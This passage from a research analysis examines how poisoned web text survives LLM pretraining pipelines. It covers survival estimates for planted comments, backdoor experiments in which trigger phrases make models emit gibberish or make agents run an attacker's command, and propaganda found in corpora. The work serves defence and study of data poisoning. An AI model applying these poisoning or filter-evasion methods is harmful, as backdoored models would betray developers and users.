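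The filter's scores did vary with topic, length and style. Gururangan and colleagues ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers and compared the scores of 10,000 opinion pieces. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" took off 5. Newspapers from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher on average. On essays from an English-language exam, the question the candidate answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

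DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers learned from different examples and may not share these exact preferences. Still, the penalty for personal pronouns resembles the tea review's result, where the score rose after the first person was removed. Neither classifier was trained directly to separate reliable news from unreliable news, and repeating the 2022 test with both would take little effort.

### Scores for planted text

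None of these experiments ran planted text through a classifier. Godey and colleagues poisoned their own models with harmless samples that teach a model to switch from English to French or German after three particular Latin words. They used 25,600 samples for each language, and the switch worked at least 89% of the time in models of all three sizes. But they added the samples to the training data themselves and did not report how any quality classifier would have ranked them.

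The classifiers' likely behaviour therefore has to be inferred. Their scores vary with style, format and subject, and a false claim can appear in text of any kind. If planted text takes a form that a classifier favours, such as a clear explanation or a question with an answer, the filter may keep it at a higher rate than ordinary pages, which would raise its share of the corpus and give it an enrichment above 1. Crude planted text should have an enrichment well below 1.

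But fluent prose doesn't guarantee a high score. In the earlier test of DCLM's full pipeline, Poison Fountain's fluent but error-filled text had an enrichment of only about 0.08 relative to FineWeb text. That figure covers every step in the pipeline, so it doesn't isolate the classifier's effect. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that these filters favour poisoned text in general.

A developer could ask the grader to assess truth, and Gaperon's prompt already does this to some extent by including accuracy among its six criteria. The grader then combines all six into one label of low, medium or high, so good grammar and organization can make up for a doubtful claim. The small model trained to reproduce these labels reaches an F1 score of 75%. It cannot look anything up, so it can learn only which features tend to go with accurate pages, and a false article can have those features too.

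Even a reliable test of the article's accuracy would do little to catch a planted comment. Both classifiers should score a truthful, well-written guide to pruning highly, and a comment planted on that page would pass with it.

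## How much planted text survives a full pipeline

A comment planted on the pruning guide enters a corpus only if the site accepts it, the extractor keeps it and the page around it passes every filter. Graf and colleagues estimated how often all of this happens. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. P(captured) is the chance that text added to such a page survives extraction. P(not filtered) is the chance that a page with surviving text passes the filters.

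### From a million pages to 1,340

To estimate the first probability, the team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. To estimate the other two, they simulated the attack to avoid harming real websites. They replaced the comments on saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through Resiliparse and the Dolma 3 filters.

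Resiliparse kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages whose comment survived, 28.8% passed the rule-based filters. Of the pages still left, 40.4% passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. Together, the filters kept 5.5%:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055

The full estimate is therefore about 0.13% (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%):

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

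The table applies these rates to a million crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page is in the crawl | | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

### What the 0.13% counts

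The 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, including the 96.6% that have no comments. Among pages that do have comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. That is one success in about 750 crawled pages, or one in about 25 pages with comments. To get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker would need to cover about 186,000 crawled pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments.

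The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, not of the finished corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that it is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but the two percentages have different denominators. The filters discard most crawled pages, so 1,340 survivors per million crawled pages would make up more than 0.13% of what remains. But to reach that level, an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that has comments, which is over 90 million pages in a snapshot of 2.7 billion.

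The estimate also leaves out some obstacles. All of the sampled pages were already in the crawl, while a real attacker has to post before the crawler visits, and a moderator may delete the comment first. A page that shows comments also may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate count by comment platform, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comments, but only 84,429 (23%) had forms that didn't require an account. If only those pages accepted the comment, the estimate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Some attackers would create accounts, so the true figure could lie between the two. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that spam protection that can't be seen in the saved HTML would lower it further.

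### The filters score the host page

Graf and colleagues also found that 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. They did not consider the difference significant.

This is expected from filters that score whole documents. Most of the losses in the table probably have little to do with the comment. A page in Portuguese fails the English filters regardless of the comments under it, and a very short or repetitive page fails the rules. In one of the team's simulations, a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia still scored about 300 times the quality threshold for its topic.

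The 5.5% therefore mostly reflects how often pages with comments survive the pipeline, and almost any short, fluent comment would survive at a similar rate. A stricter quality filter would lower the rate, but only by discarding more pages, most of them harmless.

Results vary much more when the poison makes up the entire document, as Poison Fountain's prose did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Poison Fountain also generates code, and the team ran that code through the pipeline for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the poisoned files and 95.0% of real files from GitHub. Three annotators checked a sample of 164 poisoned files and found defects in 66.5%, mostly broken logic or misuse of real programming interfaces. The filters check whether a file looks like normal source code, and the poisoned files did. The test skipped one step of a real attack, because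 StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories and someone would first have to upload the files to one.

### Why advertisements fail

An advertiser can pay to plant text on thousands of other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text ads in the more than one million advertising slots they examined on 330,567 pages from the same snapshot. Of these slots, 92.9% were empty because the ads load by script, and a few contained image banners.

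They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts, as some other crawlers do. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate embedded page, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the host page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the host page itself, but it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text from an advertiser.

The result applies to automated ad networks. The team left out sponsored articles and ads that a publisher places by hand, which can be ordinary text in the page. Those would probably survive extraction much more often, but a publisher has to agree to each one, so they are harder to place in large numbers.

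### How far the estimate carries over

HalfLife's numbers come from one pipeline, Dolma 3. Without its quality classifier, that pipeline would have kept 11.6% of the pages instead of 5.5%. FineWeb has no quality classifier, but its extractor and rules also differ from Dolma 3's, so 11.6% isn't an estimate for FineWeb. DCLM's classifier is much stricter than Dolma 3's, so DCLM might keep a far smaller share.

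The team also tested only document-level deduplication. A pipeline that removes repeated paragraphs, like DCLM's, would let through fewer copies of an attacker's identical comments. The 0.13% is best taken as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate for one route into one corpus, and it is probably high for an attacker who can't create accounts.

### Rewriting as an accidental filter

To get cleaner prose, some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training, as NVIDIA did for part of Nemotron-CC. The rephrasing also changes any poison in the page.

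To see how much poison paraphrasing removes, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters. They split each page into passages of at most 225 words and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Pages tested | Share in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repeat of the question | 310 | 1.0% |
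| A trigger in an exchange where the model gives a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% for the trigger, 70.0% for the answer |
| A plain claim that one company is better than another | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording, so it destroys word-for-word repetition and random characters, which have no meaning to keep. A claim about two companies usually survives because it doesn't depend on exact wording. In the third row, the harmful answer survives but the trigger usually doesn't, which breaks the link between them that the attacker wanted the model to learn.

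Rewriting therefore protects well against garbled poison but only weakly against false claims. If a corpus contained only rewritten pages, the 0.13% estimate would fall to about 0.09% for plain claims and to less than 0.002% for random characters. These results come from one rewriting model and one prompt, and a different prompt might drop more or fewer claims.

Rewriting does not protect against garbled text if the developer also keeps the original pages. Nemotron-CC contains both original and rewritten text, so garbled text that passed the filters could still be in the original part. Rewriting could even help a false claim spread, because several paraphrases of one page can repeat the claim in different words, and deduplication that compares wording would not match them.

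### How many poisoned documents are enough

Whether a survival rate of 0.13% is dangerous depends on how much poisoned text it takes to affect a model. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens of gibberish. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt, which in this case was responding with gibberish.

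The team measured success by how much the perplexity of a model's output rose when they added the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for any model. Extra clean text did not protect the largest model. It had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

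In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. When the team trained the model on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, so poison introduced early in training may have less effect than poison introduced late.

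An attacker would need to cover 186,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned documents through, the target Graf and colleagues use, but that target may be too low if the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or about 420,000 tokens for all 250. A 37-word comment has about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain only about 3% as much poison. Matching the total would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which at HalfLife's rate means covering over 6 million crawled pages. The experiments don't show which matters, because the documents in the main runs all came from the same range of lengths.

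The gibberish documents would also be hard to get into a corpus. The team added them straight to the training data without filtering, and the rules and classifiers work best against this kind of text. If a developer rewrote every page and 1.2% of the garbled text survived, as in Graf and colleagues' test, only about three of 250 documents would still carry the poison.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, makes a similar point in its summary. It argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set, rather than the exact number of documents, since someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer. The company also cautions that the finding may not extend to larger models or to more complex behaviours, such as bypassing a model's safety training.

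### A planted preference that fades

After pretraining a model, a developer puts it through instruction tuning before release, training it on example requests and good answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives this kind of training.

Graf and colleagues used a different kind of poison. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, compared with a clean model of the same size.

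| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001%, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the poison clearly worked, even at one token in 100,000. At that rate, the effect grew with model size. The team trained larger models on more text, so the same percentage came to about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The growing effect therefore fits Souly and colleagues' finding.

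After tuning, most of the effect was gone in the larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. The test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies, so a remaining difference of two or three points could easily be noise. The poison that looked most like ordinary prose, with no question-and-answer labels, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning.

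The poison in these runs was also more repetitive than some pipelines would allow. The team used only 40 different texts in each experiment. Each text was about 50 tokens long, so it must have appeared roughly 260 times in the largest model's training data, even at the lowest rate. A pipeline that removes repeated passages would delete many of those copies.

### A backdoor that grows stronger

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relation between model size and persistence. They studied agents, models that run commands on a user's computer, and tried to make them download and run a script from an attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent through three stages of clean training.

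One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was a file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some users' computers. For each test request, the team collected 32 answers from the agent and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command.

| Parameters | Success with the rare string | Success with the file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
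| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The backdoor's success rate rose with model size for both triggers, but it varied a lot between repeated runs of the same set-up. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues added their poison to FineWeb after Hugging Face had filtered it, so their results measure what poison does once it is in a corpus, not how much of it would get there. The most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as manuals and notes on software changes, and mostly did better than sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger. A filter designed to catch conversations in web text would miss these more dangerous documents. But nobody has run them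 through FineWeb's pipeline, and technical text containing commands may well fail some of the filtering rules it inherited.

The main runs also used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the 100 billion tokens included about 500,000 poisoned documents. The team tested smaller amounts in one run each, using the largest model and the rare string. The success rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8% with a tenth of the poison, and was 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. The slight rise is probably noise. A rate of 1.4% is low, but clean models never produced the command.

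### Why the two results point in different directions

The preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models, while the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted became stronger in them. The two experiments differ in too many ways to contradict each other directly.

The most important difference may be the planted behaviour. A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, and clean training examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently. A preference for Citroën affects answers to ordinary questions about cars, and instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, perhaps towards more balanced comparisons. Larger models may learn this more thoroughly. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are also better at retaining a rare association through later training. Neither team tested these explanations.

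The measurements differ too. Graf and colleagues compared how likely a model found two fixed answers, so a weak tendency gives a score close to 50%. Counting a success if any of 32 answers contains the command makes a weak tendency look much stronger. If each answer contains it with probability p, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^32

When p is only 2%, this is already 48%. The measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but 92.7% does not mean the agent obeyed the trigger in 92.7% of its answers.

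The variety of the poisoned text may also have helped. Hu and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of different documents on thousands of topics, while Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts. A model trained on an association in many settings is more likely to apply it in a new one, such as a conversation with a user.

The amount of poison can't explain the fading, because Graf and colleagues' larger models saw more poisoned tokens than their smaller ones and still lost more of the effect. Graf and colleagues' models were also mostly smaller than Hu and colleagues', and their sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Training both behaviours into the same models, with the same later training, would show which of these differences matters.

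| Experiment | Planted behaviour | A small amount that had an effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Not tested |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Preference for a company | About 520,000 tokens | Little or no effect |
| Hu and colleagues, largest model | Running an attacker's command | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | 1.4% success in one run |

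The similar token counts partly reflect which amounts the teams chose to test, so they don't establish a general threshold. But they suggest that a few hundred thousand tokens can be enough to change a model during pretraining, and that the lasting effect depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do.

### What has reached real corpora

Zhang and colleagues looked for suspicious text already in the archive by checking eight public sites that Reddit users had named as sources of tarpit pages or poisoned text. Common Crawl had stored 564 different generated documents from three of them. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest from tarpits, like the page that reached FineWeb.

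Propaganda sites have left a much larger trace. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages, and several research groups suspect that it aims to influence language models. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he associates with the network. He found 3,783 documents from 2013, 879,992 from 2020 and 1,966,501 from 2024.

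These counts probably greatly overstate the amount of planted text. "Pravda" is also part of the name of long-established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia. Ukrainian and Slovak made up two thirds of Brandizzi's matches, so he may have counted some of those papers' articles. He also notes that the sites carry legitimate news, and he classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. If that share held in 2024, about 53,000 documents would fall in that class.

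Brandizzi also searched a filtered corpus, NVIDIA's Nemotron. Its low-quality part contained 6,920 documents from the listed domains, or 2 per million, and its high-quality part contained 21,998, or 30 per million. Documents from these domains were 15 times as common in the text that NVIDIA's classifiers rated highly. This fits the evidence that quality classifiers reward style and subject, since the sites publish tidy news prose. But he didn't report how common other news sites were in each part, and they might show the same pattern.

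Brandizzi left English out of his Common Crawl search because including it would have taken too much computing, but Nemotron-CC is an English corpus. Dividing the Nemotron counts by the Common Crawl counts therefore would not give a valid survival rate.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, counts the pages in Common Crawl from the Pravda network's main English-language site. The number rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny share of the archive.

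DFRLab then tested whether propaganda had reached a finished model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the rest. Because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages appeared, the researchers used older material. Llama completed an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Recent News, a site from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

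DFRLab correctly concludes that being in the archive doesn't guarantee a place in a model's training data, but this test can't show that Meta's filters removed the site. Models mostly memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama may have trained on those pages once without being able to reproduce them.

Some propaganda failed for the same reason as the advertisements. Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites, uses scripts to load its articles, and the copies that DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. Press releases that circulated through the same sites were in plain HTML, and Llama could complete one of them almost word for word.

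The clearest counts from a filtered corpus are for state media that operate openly. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched English FineWeb and the multilingual FineWeb-2 for pages from government-funded or government-controlled news outlets. They found 118 million, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. Russian outlets accounted for 8.26 million pages in English and 6.22 million in other languages. These counts show that large quantities of text from such outlets pass FineWeb's filters, as one would expect from a pipeline that doesn't assess who is responsible for a page. Much of this text is ordinary news, and none of it is planted in the sense of a hidden attack.

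State media made up between 0.19% and 0.6% of the English pages in each snapshot, but far more in some smaller languages (7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur). Graf and colleagues expect planted text to have the same advantage in these languages, because there is little other text to dilute it.

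## What an attacker gains when many corpora share a filter

HalfLife measures survival in one pipeline, but an attacker may want to influence models from many developers. If those developers all use the same filter, a text that passes it for one developer passes it for all of them. This helps an attacker who has only one text much more than an attacker who has thousands of different texts.

### One planted document and five corpora

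Suppose five developers filter the same crawl, and a planted document has a 5% chance of passing each developer's filter. If the filters make independent decisions, the chance that the document enters all five corpora is

0.05^5 ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five developers use the same filter, the chance is 5%, which is 160,000 times as high.

As in the earlier example with a 10% pass rate, the document enters the same average number of corpora in both cases (here 0.25), and it has the same 5% chance of reaching one particular developer.

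### Thousands of planted documents

Suppose the attacker posts 5,000 varied documents, each with the same 5% chance of passing a filter. Every corpus receives about 250 of them, which was enough to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The five corpora receive the same documents if they share a filter and different ones if their filters are independent, but the harm is probably about the same.

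The number that gets through varies a little by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(5,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 15

so a corpus will usually receive between 220 and 280. If the attacker needs at least 250 in every corpus, sharing still matters, because five independent filters give five separate chances of falling just short. But the attacker can make up for this by posting slightly more. The table shows the chance that all five corpora receive at least 250 planted documents.

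| Planted documents | Shared filter | Independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 varied | 51% | 3% |
| 5,500 varied | 94% | 75% |
| 6,000 varied | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 5,000 in 20 groups of 250 similar documents | 64% | 11% |
| 5,000 similar documents | 5% | 0.00003% |

With 20% more documents, the attacker does almost as well against independent filters as against a shared one. The last two rows assume that a filter accepts or rejects similar documents together and that there is no deduplication. If all 5,000 documents are alike, each filter in effect makes one decision, so the result is the same as for a single document.

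The filters score the host page, so they mostly treat planted comments like varied documents, even if the comments are identical. If a comment appears on 5,000 unrelated pages, a filter makes about 5,000 separate decisions. The attack that Graf and colleagues simulated therefore gains little when developers share a filter.

Comments on only a few websites are different, since pages on the same site tend to get similar scores. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, measured how similar for ten classifiers, using 3 million pages from 532,628 sites in a Common Crawl snapshot. The measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in scores that lies between sites:

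ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between sites and σ²_within is the variance among pages on the same site. An ICC of 1 means every page on a site has the same score, and an ICC of 0 means knowing the site doesn't help predict the score. The ICC ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, so roughly half of the variation is between sites.

Ostendorff did not test whether accept-or-reject decisions cluster as strongly as scores do. If they do, the variance in the number of survivors grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of planted pages per site. With an ICC of 0.5 and five comments on each of 1,000 sites, the factor is 3, and the standard deviation rises from 15 to 27. With 500 comments on each of ten sites, it rises to about 240, nearly as large as the average. The outcome for an attacker who relies on a handful of sites therefore depends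 much more on how each filter treats those sites, and a shared filter treats them the same way for every corpus.

### When developers share only part of the decision

Developers often share some filtering steps and add their own. Suppose a document passes the shared steps with probability a and each developer's private steps with probability b, and the private steps make independent decisions. The chance that it enters all N corpora is

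P(all N) = a × b^N

The table keeps the overall chance for each corpus at 5% and moves more of the filtering into the shared steps.

| Passes shared steps (a) | Passes private steps (b) | Enters all five corpora | Enters at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |
| 50% | 10% | 1 in 200,000 | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 1 in 5,120 | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 1 in 320 | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 1 in 20 | 5% |

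Even a lenient private step makes a difference. In the fourth row, each developer's own filter rejects only half of the documents that reach it, but the document is 16 times less likely to enter every corpus than if the developers shared everything.

HalfLife's measurements give a more realistic version. Of the pages with planted comments, about 8.4% kept the comment and passed the extractor, rules and language filters of Dolma 3, and 47.1% of those passed its quality classifier. If five developers used this whole pipeline, a comment would enter all five corpora about once in 25 pages. If each of them replaced the classifier with an independent one that accepted the same share, the rate would be

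0.084 × 0.471^5 ≈ 0.002

or about once in 500 pages. Each corpus would still receive just as many planted comments as before, so the attacker would lose only the certainty that they were the same ones.

Two real classifiers never make fully independent decisions, because they tend to accept some of the same pages. The more often a private classifier agrees with the others, the less it protects against a page entering many corpora at once.

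### How often real classifiers agree

For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues ran the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot from 2021 and counted the pages each rated high quality.

| Rated as high quality by | Pages | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 1,152,821 | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's only | 4,022,294 | 35.4% |
| DCLM's only | 6,184,540 | 54.4% |
| At least one | 11,359,655 | 100% |

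DCLM's classifier accepted 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's accepted, and FineWeb-Edu's accepted 16% of the pages that DCLM's accepted. A developer using one classifier would therefore reject most of the pages that a developer using the other kept.

Two strict classifiers would rarely accept the same page even if they agreed somewhat, so it helps to compare the overlap with chance. Across 13 snapshots that included this one, FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated 8% of the text as high quality and DCLM's rated 11%. If the same shares apply to pages, the snapshot had about 65 million of them, and the comparison looks like this:

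| Case | Pages that both classifiers accept |
|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 0.9% |
| Measured by Su and colleagues | About 1.8% |
| Greatest possible agreement | 8% |

The two classifiers agreed about twice as often as they would by chance, but far less often than was possible. This estimate is rough because it mixes shares of text with counts of pages. Still, on ordinary web pages, they behave much more like independent filters than like one shared filter.

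The websites that the classifiers favoured overlapped more than the pages did. Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 sites that supplied the most high-quality pages for each classifier, and 368 sites were on both lists. That is 23% of the sites on either list, while the same measure for pages was 10%. Each classifier can select thousands of pages from a large site, with few selected by both. Britannica and NASA were among the top 20 sites for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, while IMDb and a fan-fiction archive were among the top 20 for DCLM's.

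*SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on training a small language model, found a similar difference between the two datasets. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, which test school and academic knowledge, while those trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test common sense. This fits with DCLM's text being more varied and conversational.

Ostendorff, of the Common Crawl Foundation, compared the scores twelve classifiers gave to 462,494 documents. DCLM's scores correlated weakly with most of the others and negatively (−0.459) with those from an NVIDIA quality classifier. The NVIDIA classifiers agreed with one another, as did IBM's classifiers for particular topics. FineWeb-Edu's scores were closest to those from IBM's quality classifier.

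Part of the negative correlation probably comes from language. The sample was multilingual, and the English-trained classifiers differed widely in how they scored other languages. DCLM's median score was 0.29 for non-English sites and 0.0005 for English ones, while the NVIDIA classifier scored English sites higher. An English pipeline removes most non-English pages before it runs a classifier, so developers of English corpora would probably see less disagreement between classifiers. The comparison also used a fastText imitation of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, not the original.

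But language can't explain everything. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that when Reflection tested the classifiers on English web text, DCLM's ranking had almost no relation to the reference ranking, while FineWeb-Edu's had a moderate one.

These comparisons all use ordinary pages, which an attacker's pages may not resemble. For example, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers both tend to favour exam questions, so they would agree more often on text in that form. Classifiers that share a recipe may also share a weakness, as FineWeb-Edu's and NVIDIA's do in favouring encyclopedia prose. Replacing one of these classifiers with another would therefore protect less than the low overlap between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM suggests.

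### Accepting what any filter accepts

A developer who runs several classifiers can keep a page if any of them accepts it (the union of their choices) or only if all of them do (the intersection). This choice greatly affects how many planted documents get through. The table assumes three filters, each with a 5% pass rate, and 5,000 varied planted documents.

| Filters | Any filter may accept | All filters must accept |
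|---|---|---|
| Identical | 5%, or 250 documents | 5%, or 250 documents |
| Independent | 14.3%, or 713 documents | 0.0125%, or about 1 document |

Variety among filters can help or hurt a developer, depending on how the developer combines them. Running three identical filters has the same effect as running one. If the three are independent, keeping every document that passes at least one filter nearly triples the number of planted documents, while keeping only documents that pass all three removes almost all the planted ones.

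Real classifiers show the same pattern for ordinary pages. In the 2021 snapshot, a developer would have kept 11.4 million pages by accepting those that passed either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier, and 1.2 million by requiring both. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues took the highest of three classifiers' scores. The three classifiers separately rated 9%, 11% and 14% of the text as high quality. Together they rated 25% as high quality, compared with about 30% if their decisions had been independent.

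A high score in Nemotron-CC also lets a page skip the rule-based filters. NVIDIA made this choice because the rules removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated as high quality. In a test, a model scored 54.1% on MMLU when the rules applied to all of its web text, and 57.5% when high-scoring text was exempt. But the exemption means a planted page can get past both the classifiers and the rules if one classifier mistakenly gives it a high score.

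*SmolLM2* combines finished datasets instead of scores, with 60% of its English web text from FineWeb-Edu and 40% from DCLM. The mixture came close to FineWeb-Edu's results on the knowledge tests and to DCLM's on the common-sense tests. A planted page can enter this mixture by passing either classifier, but a page that got into only FineWeb-Edu would make up a 40% smaller share of the web text than if FineWeb-Edu were used alone.

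Requiring every classifier to accept a page discards a lot of good text. In the 2021 snapshot, it would have removed 90% of the pages that at least one classifier accepted. A developer who needs trillions of tokens would probably lower each classifier's threshold to compensate, which would let some planted pages back in.

IBM's experiments for GneissWeb compared the two rules in this more realistic way. Emami Gohari and colleagues used DCLM's classifier and one of their own, and set the thresholds separately for each rule so that at least 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens remained. They also required each page to pass at least one of two simpler checks, for readability and for an unusual number of tokens per character. Models trained on the text scored as follows:

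| Rule for the two classifiers | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No further filtering of FineWeb | 50.74 |
| Both must accept | 51.29 |
| Either may accept | 51.66 |

IBM chose the "either" rule, which kept about 51% of the documents in the sample it analysed. The gain over "both" was only 0.37 points, so a developer worried about poisoning could switch to "both" with little loss in benchmark scores, at least for these small models.

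Switching rules while keeping the same amount of text doesn't necessarily reduce the number of planted documents. The "either" rule with strict thresholds can keep as many pages as the "both" rule with loose ones, but the two rules keep different kinds of pages. "Either" admits a page that one classifier scores very high and the other scores low, while "both" admits a page that gets a moderate score from each. If an attacker has adapted a text to DCLM's released classifier, the "both" rule is safer because the text must also pass IBM's. The rule gives much less protection against a bland text that neither classifier is likely to reject.

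*Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes another filter that requires agreement. It scores text from a version of FineWeb-Edu for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps only documents above the median on all three. This would keep 12.5% of the documents if the three scores were unrelated, and 50% if they all ranked the documents in the same order.

All three scores come from one model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. A single writing style could therefore raise all three at once, so requiring them to agree is a weaker safeguard than requiring agreement among three separately built classifiers. Unlike FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which reads only the beginning of a long page, the model scores the whole document in sections of 512 tokens. But it then averages the section scores, so a good article can still compensate for a bad comment. Scoring 322 million documents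 took about 2,300 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the filter

So far, sharing has changed how planted documents are distributed among corpora, but not the average number that get in. Sharing raises that average if an attacker can study a filter and adapt to it, because the same work then applies to every corpus that uses the filter. Suppose adapting a document raises its chance of passing from 5% to 20%. If all five developers use the filter, the document enters 5 × 0.20 = 1 corpus on average. If they use five unrelated filters and the attacker has studied only one, the average is 0.20 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.4.

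It is uncertain how much an attacker can gain this way. Graf and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run the released tools. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, telling it which earlier ones had survived. The comments made false claims, attacked public figures or tried to confuse a model about its identity. The revisions did not significantly increase the comments' survival rate.

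We would expect this if the host page largely determines the outcome. Revising the comment can help only on pages close to a cut-off, and even there a comment of about 37 words is usually a small part of the text.

The starting point also left little room for improvement, because GPT-4.1's first-round output was already aimed at satisfying the filters. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of feedback and further revision. It did not compare an attacker who knew about the filters with one who did not.

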